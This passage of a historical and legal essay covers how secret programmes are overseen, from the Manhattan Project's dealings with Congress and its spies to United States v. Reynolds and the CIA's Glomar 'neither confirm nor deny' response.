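Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee that funded the military, was harder to satisfy. He paid for his own trips to look for waste at Army sites, and became suspicious of Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Patterson warned Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Congress was growing impatient. About 120,000 people worked on the project, and members were hearing rumours from their constituents of great waste and expensive housing. Two weeks earlier, a House subcommittee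 had questioned Patterson about the project in a closed session. He had told them what it had cost so far but declined to answer several other questions.

Patterson and Groves then met Engel and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson reprimanded Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the public's money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Much of the discussion was about land, roads and housing. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, and Engel indicated that this might be enough for now.

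Patterson recommended that Stimson agree and suggested letting two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion" visit the main plants. Germany could have worked out the project's size from its total budget, but a bill for roads would not have revealed how to separate uranium. The War Department had refused Engel for a year before considering whether the particular information he wanted was dangerous.

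Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge that spring. Groves later claimed that the visitors were so impressed they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson warned that some of Groves's recollections should be taken with "a grain of salt", and she found no record of what Engel thought.

The managers also had their own reasons to avoid an audit. Groves's memoir repeats a remark by Patterson's assistant Jack Madigan that nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, and nobody would investigate anything else if it failed. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt about the political danger of failure and proposed a review by outside scientists. Stimson rejected the idea, pointing out that the project already employed several Nobel laureates. Those scientists were qualified, but they would have been reviewing their own work.

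### Where the secrets went

The Army wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, speeding up their own research or sabotaging the plants. It also wanted to use the bomb by surprise. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, security officers strictly enforced the need-to-know rule and divided employees into small teams that were not supposed to discuss each other's work. But the rule could not keep the design from people who needed it for their work, and several of them passed it to the Soviet Union.

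Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave Soviet couriers detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945, but he began spying in Britain in 1941 and met his American courier, Harry Gold, in New York in 1944. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets when he was about 19 and told them about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of parts used to develop implosion. George Koval, a soldier trained by Soviet military intelligence, had access to Oak Ridge and to a plant in Ohio that made part of the bomb's trigger.

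None of the spies was an outside overseer. Counterintelligence officers caught some of them at Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but missed the more damaging ones at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, though this can't be tested.

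The project's managers knew that insiders were a risk and sometimes accepted it. Army investigators suspected that J. Robert Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, but Groves ordered them to clear him in July 1943 because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". Groves weighed the benefit of including Oppenheimer against the risk, as a leak threat model requires, and his judgement proved correct. The Army does not seem to have made a similar comparison before it refused Truman and Engel.

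Secrecy worked much better against Germany and Japan. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that project leaders found no evidence of Axis espionage against the bomb. In 1940, before the Army was involved, American scientists agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. According to Arvin Quist, a historian of classification quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American measurements might have corrected their mistake.

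The German programme had other problems, including its leaders' decision in 1942 not to attempt a full industrial effort. The Department of Energy (2010) says the programme was little nearer to producing a bomb, although the Allies kept fearing it until a US intelligence mission investigated in 1944. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, hidden microphones recorded their disbelief. Japan's leaders had no specific warning of the attack either. Secrecy succeeded against both countries, even though seven legislators were briefed and Engel visited Oak Ridge.

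### The legislators who talked

Even so, if Rayburn's memory was right, one of the very few legislators who knew about the bomb apparently told a reporter. Rayburn later told a historian that he had seen the two men talking and noticed the congressman's guilty expression. As Edmondson recounted in Statecraft, Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter never wrote it. Nothing suggests that the secret reached Germany or Japan.

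A more damaging disclosure may have come from Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee. In June 1943, the month of Stimson's call to Truman, May told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too shallow. Newspapers printed the remark. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, later blamed it for the loss of as many as ten submarines and 800 men.

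Lockwood's estimate may be too high. A US Navy report concluded that Japanese forces never discovered how deep the submarines could go, and it did not establish whether they changed their depth-charge settings because of May. Submarine losses could also have risen for other reasons, such as more patrols and better Japanese equipment. But May had revealed a fact that an enemy could use by adjusting a fuse, and he did not need to know that fact to oversee the Army.

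Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado made the other famous disclosure on November 1, 1949, during a television programme about whether there was too much secrecy around atomic energy. Johnson, who wanted more secrecy, said that American scientists were trying to build a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. He sat on the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, and the government was then debating in secret whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman was furious. He announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the weapon would go ahead.

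Johnson probably revealed less to the Soviet Union than to the American public, because Fuchs had already given the Soviets information about early hydrogen bomb research. He did confirm that the work was continuing, which was of some use to Soviet planners. His blunder also let Americans debate the weapon before the president decided.

Four years before that broadcast, May and Johnson had sponsored the War Department's bill to control atomic energy, which included prison sentences for revealing atomic secrets. Their support for secrecy did not make them discreet, and a manager who objected to briefing either man after his disclosure would have had good evidence for the objection. That evidence would not have applied to Engel, who kept asking questions but, as far as the record shows, never revealed the bomb.

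Newspapers reported May's and Johnson's remarks within weeks, but the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s. Anyone who uses famous leaks to judge the risk will therefore overestimate legislators' share of it.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The need-to-know rule also created a danger inside the project. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described it in his 1975 lecture "Los Alamos from Below". Oak Ridge was enriching uranium, increasing its share of uranium-235, the kind that can power a bomb. Most people there did not know what the uranium was for. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, went to inspect the work and saw men wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. When he asked whether they would handle it the same way after enrichment, they said they would.

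When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. With enough uranium in one place, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. Even without a nuclear explosion, the burst of radiation can kill people nearby. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235. A chain reaction can therefore start in a solution with far less uranium than a bomb needs.

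Los Alamos physicists calculated how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman went there to explain the results. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people at the plant understood the danger. By Feynman's account, the senior officer thought about it for a few minutes and then let him explain. The engineers changed their plans for handling and storing the uranium.

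Feynman was a practised storyteller speaking some 30 years later, so the dialogue may be embellished. David Hawkins's official history of wartime Los Alamos supports his main point, that the laboratory's theorists worked on the danger of chain reactions in the Oak Ridge plants. The hazard was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

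The Army had little to gain by keeping this from the staff. Physicists had published the effect of slow neutrons in the 1930s, so German scientists already knew about it. Telling the Oak Ridge engineers meant more people could guess that the plant was part of a bomb project, but otherwise they would have stacked the uranium without knowing what might happen. Segrè could spot the problem because he had a clearance, understood the physics and did not work for the plant's managers. He was in practice a cleared outsider, although he came from another part of the same project.

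Some scientists also complained that the divisions between teams had slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if people in different compartments had been able to combine what they knew. Szilard had fought with Groves for years and his figure is impossible to check, but the National Counterintelligence Center reports that the physicist Arthur Compton and Groves's own scientific adviser had milder worries about the divisions.

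### The dissent that stayed inside

By the summer of 1945, some of the project's scientists were objecting to the planned use of the bomb. Because the project was secret, they could tell almost nobody except the officials they disagreed with.

In June, a committee of seven scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. It warned that a surprise attack would damage trust in the United States and lead to a nuclear arms race. Franck took the document to Washington but could not see Stimson, and there is no clear evidence that Stimson read it.

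Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, and its scientific panel considered the idea of a demonstration. The panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported that it could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee also met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, which were all working on the project. Byrnes, a former senator, sat on the committee, but no serving member of Congress did.

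Szilard then organised a petition to Truman. The final version, dated July 17, 1945, had 70 signatures, including his own. It asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless he had made the surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard sent the petition through official channels to avoid breaking the security rules. Groves's office held it until August 1. By then Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and he apparently never saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a reply from Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, who sent Groves notes of a 1943 conversation with Szilard.

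The Army had good reason to keep Szilard's petition from Japan in July 1945, because it would have revealed that the bomb existed. That did not justify keeping it from the president, who already knew about the bomb. An informed congressional committee might also have heard the objections. It probably would not have changed the decision, since several leading scientists had considered a demonstration and rejected it, but its members would have known that the people who built the bomb disagreed about using it. The Army still refused to let Szilard publish the petition after the war.

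### The Smyth Report

The project's managers had already realised that they could not keep everything secret once they used the bomb, so they asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write a history that the government could publish. Ptak (2008), in *Secretary of War Henry Stimson's Diary Entry for 1 August 1945*, reproduces Stimson's note of a meeting with Groves and two aides about the draft. Stimson would have preferred to publish nothing, but he expected scientists to start talking and hoped that a careful official account would stop them from revealing something worse.

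The government released the Smyth Report on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. To decide what could go into it, Groves and his advisers had agreed on written rules. A piece of information first had to be important for understanding the project or useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
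- They could deduce it from published work and the fact that the bomb had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
- A group of about 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

These rules took account of what an adversary already knew and how long a secret was likely to last. They also set a boundary for the project's scientists, who could discuss what was in the book but had to keep quiet about the rest.

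The boundary between public and secret information was not perfect. The first version of the Smyth Report mentioned that waste products had interfered with the Hanford reactors, which was useful to anyone building a reactor. Censors removed the passage from the Princeton University Press edition, but the Soviet translation restored it. Because the first version was already public, the cut had shown Soviet readers that the passage mattered.

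According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the project's early records often left out plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons. An investigator who waited until after the war to read them could not always tell what people in the meetings had been discussing.

### How Congress is told now

Congress rejected the May–Johnson bill and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike Truman's committee, which had relied on Stimson's goodwill, the Joint Committee had a legal right to request information and a permanent staff to help interpret it.

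Letting overseers in did create new risks. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington, and the FBI never found it. The document was an extract from a history that the committee's staff had compiled from secret records, which made the secrets easier to carry off than they had been in the original files. Wheeler, however, was one of the programme's own scientists.

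Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. The rules for notifying Congress of secret programmes now depend on the type of programme.

| Type of notice | What it covers | Who in Congress receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covert action notice | Secret operations to influence events abroad | The two intelligence committees |
| "Gang of Eight" notice | Covert actions for which the president restricts notice | The four party leaders in the House and Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee |
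| Annual special access report | Defense Department special access programmes | The armed services committees, the appropriations committees and their defence subcommittees |
| Waived special access report | Programmes for which the defense secretary withholds information from the normal report | The chair and senior minority member of each of those defence committees |

The law on special access programmes, 10 U.S.C. 119, requires the defense secretary to report on them by March 1 each year. The report must give the total budget request and, for each programme in that budget, a description, its major milestones and its costs. The department must also notify the committees and wait 30 days before starting a new programme.

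The secretary can waive these requirements, case by case, after finding that including the information would harm national security. The withheld information and the reason for the waiver then go only to the senior members in the last row of the table. The department therefore cannot lawfully use a waiver to hide a programme from everyone in Congress, as the War Department hid the bomb until 1944. But it can tell far fewer members, and the officials who run the programme can themselves argue for the waiver.

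The members who receive a restricted notice can question officials, raise objections with the president and try to cut the programme's funding through the secret parts of spending bills. Their power over funding is considerable because they lead the committees that write those bills. But they cannot freely explain to their colleagues why the funding should be cut or share the technical details with an engineer of their choice, and their own staff may not have access. If something goes wrong later, officials can say that Congress knew about the programme.

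A member of Congress could reveal a secret in a speech or hearing, and the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. Congress can still punish a member who reveals secrets, and the executive branch might tell that member less in the future.

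Senator Jay Rockefeller chose not to go public after a restricted 2003 briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In a handwritten letter, he told Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the Senate Intelligence Committee's secure offices. The surveillance continued, and the New York Times revealed it more than two years later.

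## United States v. Reynolds and the accident report no judge read

Rockefeller could object to the NSA's surveillance only in private, but people who believe a secret programme has harmed them can sue, and a judge can order the government to produce evidence. The government's main defence is the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of court on the ground that disclosure would harm national security. Fisher's *The State Secrets Privilege* describes how the Bush administration invoked the privilege against the lawsuits that followed when newspapers revealed the surveillance in December 2005. The administration relied on *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 decision about a plane crash.

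### The crash and the lawsuit

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment from Project Banshee, an attempt to build a pilotless guided weapon. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers.

The three civilians' widows, Phyllis Brauner, Elizabeth Palya and Patricia Reynolds, sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Air Force first relied on a regulation that kept accident reports inside the chain of command. It invoked military secrecy only after the trial judge had rejected that argument.

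Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter then filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a secret mission. The service's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors, who could reread their earlier statements and testify about anything that wasn't classified. Harmon also argued that witnesses would speak less freely to crash investigators if their statements became public, which is a sensible reason for confidentiality but is unrelated to keeping secrets from an enemy.

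Judge William Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they held secrets. It refused, so he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. The appeals court agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed in March 1953 without reading the report. Three justices dissented without writing an opinion, which, as Rudenstine (2013) noted in *The Irony of a Faustian Bargain*, helped to hide the disagreement. The government had sought a broader power for department heads to withhold any document whenever they thought the public interest required it, but the majority declined to decide that question.

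### The Court's test

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wanted to avoid two extremes. If judges accepted every claim, they would be leaving the evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". If they always demanded to see the evidence, they might expose the secret. He borrowed a compromise from the right against self-incrimination, under which witnesses don't have to reveal a crime in order to prove that answering a question would expose it. The resulting test has five parts:

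1. Only the government can claim the privilege. A private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make the claim formally, after considering the matter personally.
3. The judge decides whether the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
4. The more the litigant needs the evidence, the more closely the judge examines the claim.
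5. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the evidence stays out, however badly the litigant needs it.

Under Reynolds, a judge shouldn't insist on reading the evidence, even in private, if the circumstances alone show that disclosing it would be dangerous. The litigant's need for the evidence affects how closely the judge examines the secrecy claim, but it can't outweigh a real secret. The judge therefore never compares the harm of disclosure with the harm of leaving a dangerous fault unexamined, even though that comparison determines whether the secrecy is justified.

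In the widows' case, Vinson inferred the danger from the flight's purpose. The plane was testing secret electronics, so the accident report might well refer to them. He thought the widows' need was weak because they had turned down the offer to question the survivors. He added that nothing suggested the electronics had caused the crash, so the widows should have been able to prove the cause without revealing secrets.

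That last point also supports the widows' case, because if the electronics had nothing to do with the fire, the pages about the engine could probably have been separated from any about the electronics. The Court instead treated the report as something to release or withhold in full. The survivors' testimony was also an imperfect substitute for the report, since they could describe the flight but might not have known what the maintenance staff on the ground had failed to do.

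The widows pointed out that in a criminal case the government can withhold such evidence only by letting the defendant go free. Vinson replied that the rule was meant to restrain the government as a prosecutor. In this case, he said, the government was the defendant, and people could sue it only on terms it had accepted.

The Court sent the case back to Kirkpatrick. The widows' lawyers apparently questioned the survivors, and the families then settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award. The Department of Justice argued in its 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States* that Kirkpatrick might still have examined the secrecy claim more closely if the survivors' testimony had failed to explain the crash, but the settlement ended the case before this could be tested.

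### What the report contained

Albert Palya's daughter, Judith Loether, was seven weeks old when he died. In February 2000 she found a website selling old Air Force accident reports, which the Air Force had opened to the public in 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, she paid $63 for 220 pages and 15 photographs. She wanted to know about her father's secret work and was disappointed to find nothing about his project apart from a reference to removing secret equipment from the crash site.

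She found a record of mistakes. The pilot had shut off the wrong engine. Maintenance supervisors had not carried out technical orders for the aircraft, and nobody had installed the heat shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press likewise said the papers mentioned the secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence behind the accident.

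The papers did contain some facts about the mission, including the name of the 3150th Electronics Squadron and its project's need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and operate at 20,000 feet or above. They also described the repairs the Air Force had ordered for the B-29's engine and mechanical problems.

### Cover-up or caution

Loether and other relatives of the dead men concluded that the Air Force had lied to hide its negligence. They asked the Supreme Court to correct the 1953 judgment, but it refused in June 2003. They then sued the government in a federal trial court for fraud on the courts, seeking the money their families had given up in the settlement, plus interest.

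The government replied that the Air Force had reason for caution in 1950, when the Cold War was beginning and the B-29 was still in service. In its 2003 filing, the government also argued that the Air Force had never said these documents "in fact contained" military secrets, and that officials had worried that secrets might be embedded in them. This argument was probably meant to rebut the charge of lying, but it exposes a weakness in the *Reynolds* test, which lets an official keep a document out of court without swearing that it contains a secret.

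The trial court accepted the government's argument about harm and dismissed the suit. It found that details of the B-29's faults and their remedies "could surely compromise national security" in the wrong hands, and that officials in 1950 could judge the danger better than anyone could with hindsight.

The appeals court upheld the dismissal on a narrower ground. For a fraud claim based on false sworn statements, the relatives had to show that the statements could not be read as true. Finletter had warned against disclosing the airplane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". Aldisert (2005), writing for a unanimous panel in *Herring v. United States*, concluded that "its" could reasonably refer to the B-29 as well as to the electronics. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in their brief to the Supreme Court. The report did describe how the plane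 worked, so Finletter's statement could be read as true.

*Herring* therefore cleared the Air Force of fraud without deciding whether the report contained dangerous information about the secret project. Aldisert added that a court deciding that question would owe the government some deference, because nobody could say with certainty what might have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

Soviet engineers had copied the B-29 from American bombers that landed in their territory in 1944, and they flew the copies in public in 1947. An account of American repairs might still have helped Soviet mechanics somewhat, although the copy had a different engine. It was also public knowledge that bombers could be flown by remote control. The Los Angeles Times reported that a drone aircraft flew over Washington with journalists on board in January 1947. The workings of Banshee's equipment were secret,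 but the accident report did not describe them.

The Department of Justice acknowledged in its brief that it knew of no indication that engine fires in other B-29s were classified at the time of the trial. It also pointed out that the government's brief in *Reynolds* had argued mainly for a general power to withhold documents and had given only a few pages to military secrets. This suggests that officials may have been defending a rule that outsiders never see accident reports, and used secrecy because that argument was most likely to win. That explanation falls between fraud and careful concern about the Soviet Union.

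Some evidence does point to concealment. Rudenstine concluded that the government had given two false answers to the widows' written questions. That makes it harder to trust the Air Force's account, though it doesn't prove that Finletter knew his claim was misleading. Wilson Brown, the relatives' lawyer, came to think that the solicitor general, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, had not been told what was in the report. If Brown was right, the government's lawyers defended the secrecy claim knowing no more about the report's contents than the justices did.

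### What a judge could have learned

According to the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, the justices could have let the widows' award stand or had a judge inspect the report privately. The Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security* summarises this argument from his book of the same name. In a private inspection, which lawyers call in camera review, the judge reads the document alone, and the other side doesn't see it unless the judge orders its release.

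Kirkpatrick could have read the whole file in a day or so. He would have seen that it barely mentioned the electronics and dealt at length with the engines and the crew. He could then have asked Harmon to identify the dangerous passages and given the widows the rest. Removing the squadron's name and the altitude would not have hurt their case, since neither had any bearing on who was to blame for the fire.

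Letting one judge read the file would have added very little to the risk of a leak. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, Congress has since let judges read secret evidence in criminal cases and approve an unclassified summary in its place. Congress also lets them inspect disputed records privately in freedom-of-information cases, including any about government AI rules.

Reading the file would not have told Kirkpatrick whether the altitude mattered to a Soviet analyst who already had related information, or whether the Air Force had left out a document. He was not an aircraft engineer, and because he would have read the file in private, the widows' lawyers could not have pointed out mistakes in the government's explanation. A cleared technical expert working for the court could have helped with the engineering, but to assess the mosaic argument, the judge would still have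 depended heavily on officials to explain what an adversary knew.

Private inspection by a judge also can't help a litigant whose evidence really is secret. If every useful page had described Banshee's equipment, Kirkpatrick could have confirmed the government's secrecy claim, and under the Supreme Court's test the widows would have had to make their case without the report.

### The privilege since 1953

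The government invoked the state secrets privilege five times between 1953 and 1970 and 50 times between 1970 and 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some cases concerned whether weapons worked. The families of 37 sailors killed when Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* sued the contractors responsible for its antimissile system, but the privilege blocked the suit. In 2003 it ended a suit by an engineer who accused a defence contractor of submitting false test results for an antimissile vehicle.

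Judges had also begun to dismiss suits at the outset instead of only excluding evidence. Rudenstine described cases in which they did so because a trial might accidentally reveal a secret, or because the defendant needed secret evidence to defend itself.

The privilege can cost the government money too. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors had failed to deliver a stealth aircraft on time, and the Navy wanted about $1.35 billion back. They replied that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court granted neither side relief. The contractors kept the money but could not collect damages.

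Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 left the *Reynolds* test in place. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted evidence from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. A European court had already found that the prison was in Poland, but the US government had never confirmed it. The justices voted six to three to dismiss his request. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation and could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services.

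Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, pointed to what the *Reynolds* report turned out to contain and argued that judges should review such claims more closely. Breyer's answer is partly persuasive, because a foreign partner that was promised silence may care about an official admission even after the facts are public. But this argument concerns a broken promise and doesn't show that an adversary would learn anything new about the prison's location.

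In the other case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in California sued, saying that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. The surveillance law lets judges privately review certain evidence to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. A lower court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, who had been on the *Herring* panel as an appeals judge. The Court did not decide whether the privilege justified dismissing the suit, and returned the case to the lower courts.

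A judge can still choose to read the evidence, but officials can resist. In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the privilege to avoid giving Judge James Boasberg details of flights that had taken Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, even though he had offered to receive those details under seal. Two weeks later the Supreme Court lifted his order against such removals because the migrants had sued in the wrong court, without ruling on the secrecy claim.

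The government also continues to use the privilege in commercial disputes over technology. In August, Lidgett (2026) reported in *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* that the government had used it to end a patent and copyright suit over software for identifying objects.

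## The Glomar response and other ways to discuss an unconfirmed programme

When officials claim the state secrets privilege, they usually admit that there is a secret. But when a programme's existence is itself secret, even refusing to release its records would reveal it. American agencies avoid this by refusing to say whether they have any records. Lawyers call this the Glomar response, after the ship Hughes Glomar Explorer.

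### The ship and the reporter

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii, according to Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014). The CIA spent six years on Project Azorian, its plan to raise the wreck. It built a huge ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and the businessman Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about mining manganese from the seabed. In the summer of 1974 the crew tried to lift the submarine from a depth of 16,500 feet. The attempt only partly succeeded, according to the National Archives' *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*.

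The secret began to come out after armed burglars broke into a Hughes safe holding a document about the project. CIA director William Colby persuaded most of the big American news organisations to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broke it on March 18, 1975. Three days later Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for Rolling Stone, asked the CIA for its records of Colby's approaches to the press, but not for information about how the ship worked. The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested", in the wording given by OGIS (2024), the federal office that helps settle disputes over records requests.

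Phillippi sued, and the trial judge sided with the CIA after privately reading two secret affidavits. Unredacted's history says that a judge agreed with the CIA, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). Phillippi had accepted that the government might sometimes need to hide whether records existed, but argued that the CIA should have to defend its refusal in public as far as it could. The appeals court agreed. It required the agency to file a public affidavit explaining its reasons in as much detail as possible, and Phillippi could then question them. The judge could turn to secret evidence only after that, if it was still necessary.

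An agency that withholds records normally has to produce a Vaughn index, which describes each record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The court did not demand an index at this stage, because a list would have confirmed that records existed. Judge George MacKinnon dissented because he thought the CIA's own statute exempted it from revealing its functions, so it had nothing further to prove.

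In May 1977 the new Carter administration admitted that the CIA had run the project and had tried to keep it out of the news, so the judges never had to decide whether this refusal was justified. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1981), the agency acknowledged 154 documents, released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four.

Phillippi went back to court for the rest and lost. Judge Malcolm Wilkey pointed out that the public had now heard two plausible explanations of the ship, first manganese and then the submarine, and that the submarine might be a second cover story, prepared in case the first one failed. If the CIA confirmed true leaks and stayed silent about false ones, foreign intelligence services would soon learn to tell them apart. He also thought official confirmation might humiliate the Soviet government, even if it already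 knew the facts.

The submarine story turned out to be true. In 1992 CIA director Robert Gates gave Russian president Boris Yeltsin a film of the burial at sea of Soviet sailors whose bodies the ship had recovered, and in 2010 the CIA released much of an internal history of the project. Wilkey's reason for treating all leaks alike did not depend on there being another mission, but it could justify secrecy indefinitely, since officials can always say that a well-known story might be a cover for something else. His worry about humiliating the Soviet government was easier to test, and it no longer applied after the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

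### Why everyone has to get the same answer

If an agency tells nine people that it has no records on the subject they asked about, and then tells a tenth that it can neither confirm nor deny having any, the tenth knows that it has records. The Justice Department's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) used this example to explain why law enforcement agencies should give the same reply to everyone who requests the investigative file on a named person, whether or not there is a file.

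A calculation shows how much an uneven policy gives away. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret programme exists. If it does exist, officials always refuse to answer. If it doesn't, they usually deny it but refuse 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the programme exists once officials have refused:

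(0.10 × 1) ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.10 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 53%

The refusal makes the outsider's estimate that the programme exists more than five times as high. If officials refuse every time, the probability stays at 10% (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90)), and the outsider learns nothing from a refusal.

| How often officials refuse when there is no programme | Chance that the programme exists, after a refusal |
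|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 18% |
| 90% of the time | 11% |
| Always | 10% |

Officials can occasionally give an honest denial without revealing much, since if they refuse to answer 90% of the time, a refusal raises an outsider's estimate that a programme exists by only about one point. But even if they always refuse, they can't undo what people have already learned elsewhere. Someone who was 90% sure about the Glomar Explorer from newspaper reports would still have been 90% sure after the CIA's reply.

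A refusal to confirm or deny can also conceal the absence of a programme. ICO's *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*, guidance from the British regulator of information rights, describes a request for a list of advanced weapons that the Ministry of Defence might or might not have. The tribunal reasoned that a hostile state would benefit from either answer, because it could prepare countermeasures if the weapons existed and avoid that effort if they did not. An authority can refuse to confirm or deny without first checking whether it holds the information. The regulator advises authorities to publish a policy on when they will do so, apply it consistently, and limit it to the kinds of information that need it.

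The US Navy was using the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" before the CIA built the Glomar Explorer. For decades it would not say whether any particular vessel carried nuclear weapons, even when the vessel had none aboard. In 1985 New Zealand, which barred nuclear weapons from its ports, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the United States would not say whether it carried any. The United States then suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand. The Buchanan may have had no nuclear weapons aboard, but if American officials had said so, their silence about the next ship would have been stronger evidence that it carried them.

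### What uniform refusal hides

In the calculation, nine out of ten uniform refusals concern programmes that don't exist, so the public loses nine honest denials for each secret officials protect. Officials give the same reply about the tenth programme whether or not it is lawful and well run.

Privacy International's *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018) shows that a refusal to confirm or deny can cover even the rules for using a technology. The campaign group asked British police bodies about IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to identify nearby phones. Its request included the rules on when police could use them, when they needed a warrant and how long they could keep the data. All the bodies refused to confirm or deny that they held any of this information. Criminals might have changed their habits if they had learned that the local force owned such a device,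 but it is much harder to see how they could have used a rule about warrants.

British tribunals have set some limits on refusals to confirm or deny. One case in the regulator's guidance concerned a request for the cabinet minutes on an air campaign that the government had already announced. The tribunal thought that such a refusal would usually be "unreal" when a department had announced a decision or was obviously responsible for it. The Cabinet Office lost because it argued that releasing the contents of the minutes would do harm, when it needed to show what harm would come from simply saying whether it held them.

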